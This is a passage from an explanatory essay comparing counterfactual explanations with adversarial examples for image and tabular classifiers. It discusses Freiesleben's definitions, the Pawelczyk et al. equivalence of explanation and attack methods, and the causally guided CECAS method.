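A weaker version of Browne and Swift's view survives this reply. They say a hidden unit means "whiskers" only to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers. The same standard applies to the word "cage", since the classifier may respond to cages or to any crossing lines in blue water. Testing it on photographs of fishing nets and underwater fences would help show which.

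Zaher and colleagues agree that realism alone cannot separate explanations from attacks, but think a suitable distance can. By their measures, a distance based on a robust network's features produces meaningful changes where other distances produce adversarial ones. They disagree with Browne and Swift less than it seems, since this distance works by bringing in features that match what people see.

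### The true label and the closest alternative

Freiesleben draws the line with two definitions. In both, x is the original input, f is the classifier and d is a distance:

counterfactual: an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the smallest possible d(x, x′)

adversarial: an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε, and a label that is wrong

The main argument for distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples is a thought experiment. Suppose a perfect classifier gave the correct label to every image that has one. It would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some other image would be the closest one with a different label. The two therefore differ, even though the same search can find both.

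By these definitions, the reef picture with the grid is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and "white shark" is the wrong label for a picture without a shark. It is probably not a counterfactual, because the search maximised confidence instead of minimising the change. When the same researchers altered the same photograph towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared. If people agree that it is a tiger shark, that picture is not adversarial, but it is probably not a counterfactual either. Both pictures fit Freiesleben's term "contrastive explanation", which covers an understandable presentation of any differently labelled input in contrast to the original.

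A counterfactual should make the smallest change that works, because a larger one can include changes that do not matter. Suppose a higher income is enough to get a loan, but the bank shows an applicant an alternative with both a higher income and a different gender. The applicant might conclude that gender played a part, although the classifier ignored it. Some of the bars in the reef picture could also be unnecessary.

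The strict definition of a counterfactual tends to exclude the images that people can interpret, because people need larger changes than a robust classifier does. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less essential of the two conditions, and accepts that an input that is close but not the closest may still give a relevant explanation.

The condition about the true label also has limits. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank or a court uses a classifier to make decisions, there may be no independent truth to check those decisions against. In that case, nobody can say whether an altered application has the wrong label. Most photographs have a correct label, but the search never uses it. The same procedure, classifier and starting photograph gave a shark in one case and bars in the other, and only a person looking at the results could tell which was which.

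The wrong label makes the picture useful for finding faults. Freiesleben suggests that a future definition could describe adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustifiably affect the prediction. The grid fits this description because a cage around the diver does not make a fish a white shark, and the grid is also why a developer would want to see the picture.

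### When the two procedures give the same answer

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the outputs of methods for explaining classifiers with those of methods for attacking them. The comparison is mathematical rather than conceptual.

Near the original input, they approximate the classifier's score by a linear function, f(x) = w · x + b, with the decision boundary at zero. The method of Wachter and colleagues, with a target score s and squared Euclidean distance, then changes the input by:

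δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point on the boundary, changes it by:

δ = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

A third method, the attack by Carlini and Wagner, changes the input by c · w, where c is a setting. All three methods move the input along w and differ only in how far. They make the same change when the target score s is zero, the penalty λ approaches zero and c equals −f(x)/‖w‖². Wachter and colleagues' procedure approaches this case because it keeps raising the weight of the target relative to the distance. The paper that compares the methods gives λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) instead, which does not fit its own formula.

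Suppose that w is (3, 4), so ‖w‖² is 25, and that the original score is −10. DeepFool changes the input by (1.2, 1.6) and reaches the boundary exactly. With λ = 1, the explanation method changes it by about (1.15, 1.54) and stops only 0.08 short of the boundary, at a score of −0.38.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the results can be. The limit for the explanation method and DeepFool is:

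‖ (I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) · (s − f(x)) / λ + I · f(x) / ‖w‖² ‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix. In the example, the limit is 48, about 600 times the actual difference. It is so loose because the matrix norm also counts directions in which neither method moves the input. No result in their experiments exceeded the limits, but limits this loose would be hard to exceed.

Their direct comparisons are better evidence. They used tables of data about people instead of images, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they ranked the inputs by how much each method changed them. A correlation of 1 means two methods produced the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks. Two of the methods search with a generator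 that has learned what realistic data look like.

| Attack | Wachter method, COMPAS | Explanation with a generator, COMPAS | Wachter method, Adult | Explanation with a generator, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Attack with a generator | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

An explanation method and an attack that search the same way agree almost completely. Two explanation methods that search differently probably agree less, since each closely matches a different kind of attack. A method's output therefore depends more on how it searches than on its purpose. The comparison let the methods change every input, including those a person could not change in real life. Restricting such inputs would give more varied results.

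Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether banks that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. They cannot answer this from their results, because none of their measurements uses the true label. Under Freiesleben's definitions, the same output could be an attack on one classifier and a fair explanation of another. Their result is less surprising for images, because the search that produced the grid differs from a targeted attack on a robust classifier only in its purpose.

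### Many pictures, high confidence and missing shadows

Many different pictures satisfy the definition, which is a problem even for people who accept the name. Freiesleben notes that several counterfactuals can be equally close to the original and give incompatible explanations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a small example in which a quantity is the sum of two others, both equal to 1. If the sum had been 3 instead of 2, either part could have been 2, or both could have been 1.5. A further quantity that depends on the two parts would then have been 3, 4 or 3.5.

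The search behind the reef picture kept only the most confident of five runs. If another run had drawn a shark with slightly lower confidence, that picture would not be shown. A viewer might then conclude that bars are necessary for the classifier to label an image a white shark, when they are only the most effective of several changes. Showing all five pictures would take no extra computation, although five searches cannot cover every possibility.

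Keeping the picture classified with the highest confidence also conflicts with the usual description of a counterfactual as a minimal change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, make the more modest claim that such pictures reveal the changes to which a model responds most strongly. That description fits the reef picture better, because the picture shows that adding bars strongly raises the score for "white shark" but not how few bars would have been enough.

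The last difficulty is that changing an image's pixels does not necessarily preserve the causal links between things in the scene. A real shark would hide the coral behind it, cast a shadow and scare away small fish. The search need not add a shadow unless one raises the score. Boreiko and colleagues cite a survey with five criteria for counterfactual explanations. Their own aims include three of these, which are reaching the target class, changing little and looking realistic. They omit preserving causal relations between features and whether a person could bring the change about.

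This omission does no harm when someone is studying the classifier, because a shark without a shadow can still show that the classifier responds to the shape of a fin. It matters when they use the picture to predict what a real photograph would look like.

### Adding causal guidance to the search

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to build causal relations into the search. Their method, CECAS, divides what lies behind an image into causal factors, which determine the correct label, and spurious factors, which merely tend to occur with it. The search may change the causal factors but should leave the spurious ones alone. It works as follows:

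1. Train a separate network to split the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part.
2. Train a small extra classifier to predict the label from the spurious part alone.
3. Alter the image with PGD towards the target class, and penalise any change in the extra classifier's output. A weight, α, sets the strength of the penalty.
4. During the search, pass the image through a diffusion model to remove fine noise, as in ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues.
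5. Mark the areas that need to change, and use the diffusion model to blend them into the original photograph.

On ImageNet, CECAS changed the classifier's answer more often than ACE did.

| Change | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrel horse to zebra | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| Cougar to cheetah | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Persian cat to Egyptian cat | 80.0% | 83.3% |

These percentages would fit a test with 30 photographs per pair, in which case the two methods differ by one photograph on the cats. In its own paper, ACE with l2 distance also succeeded at least 95% of the time on the last two pairs. That test changed photographs in both directions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but ACE's settings clearly matter.

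Success rates do not show whether the causal guidance works. For faces, a more relevant measure is the average number of other attributes that change by accident, such as a beard appearing when the search should only add a smile. Neither ACE nor the earlier method DiME has causal guidance.

| Photographs and attribute | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
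| CelebA, gender | 4.91 | 5.44 | 4.53 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 2.52 | 2.76 | 2.42 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.33 |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 7.55 | 9.66 | 8.30 |

CECAS changed fewer unrelated attributes than ACE in four of the five tests, but DiME changed the fewest in three. DiME has other weaknesses, including lower confidence in the target class. The guidance may help, but not enough to beat an unguided method consistently. On traffic scenes, ACE's pictures also had a better FID (9.5 against 15.3).

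Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, rate the images. It gave CECAS the highest average score in seven of eight tests, sometimes by a small margin, such as 8.24 against 8.14 out of 10. They report no study with human participants.

The more serious problem is that the guidance can hide the classifier's faults. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing those factors rarely gives a useful explanation. For someone looking for faults, such changes are often useful. If CECAS recognised the cage as spurious, it would discourage the grid and push the search towards drawing a shark. The result would look more like a sensible counterfactual, but it would hide the fault that the original picture revealed.

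When they raised α on photographs of smiles, a smaller share of the pictures changed the classifier's answer. They conclude that many of the earlier successes had depended on spurious shortcuts. A user who sees only the pictures made with the penalty would miss this important information about the classifier.

CECAS may also fail to identify the cage as spurious. The network that separates the causal part from the spurious part learns to give the causal part as much influence on the label as possible and to keep the two parts independent. Cages and white sharks often appear together in the training photographs, so a cage helps to predict the label, and the network could put it in the causal part. The photographs alone do not show that the label is correct because of the fish rather than the bars.

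One of the paper's comparisons shows the same conflict. When ACE edited photographs of some women to make them look older, it added dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data. CECAS did not add these patches. If the classifier does use a dark chin as a sign of age, ACE's picture was the more faithful explanation, even if it looked odd. Darkening only the chin in ordinary photographs of women would show whether the classifier uses this feature. Comparing pictures made with and without the penalty would also help, because a feature that appears only without it is a good candidate for this kind of test.
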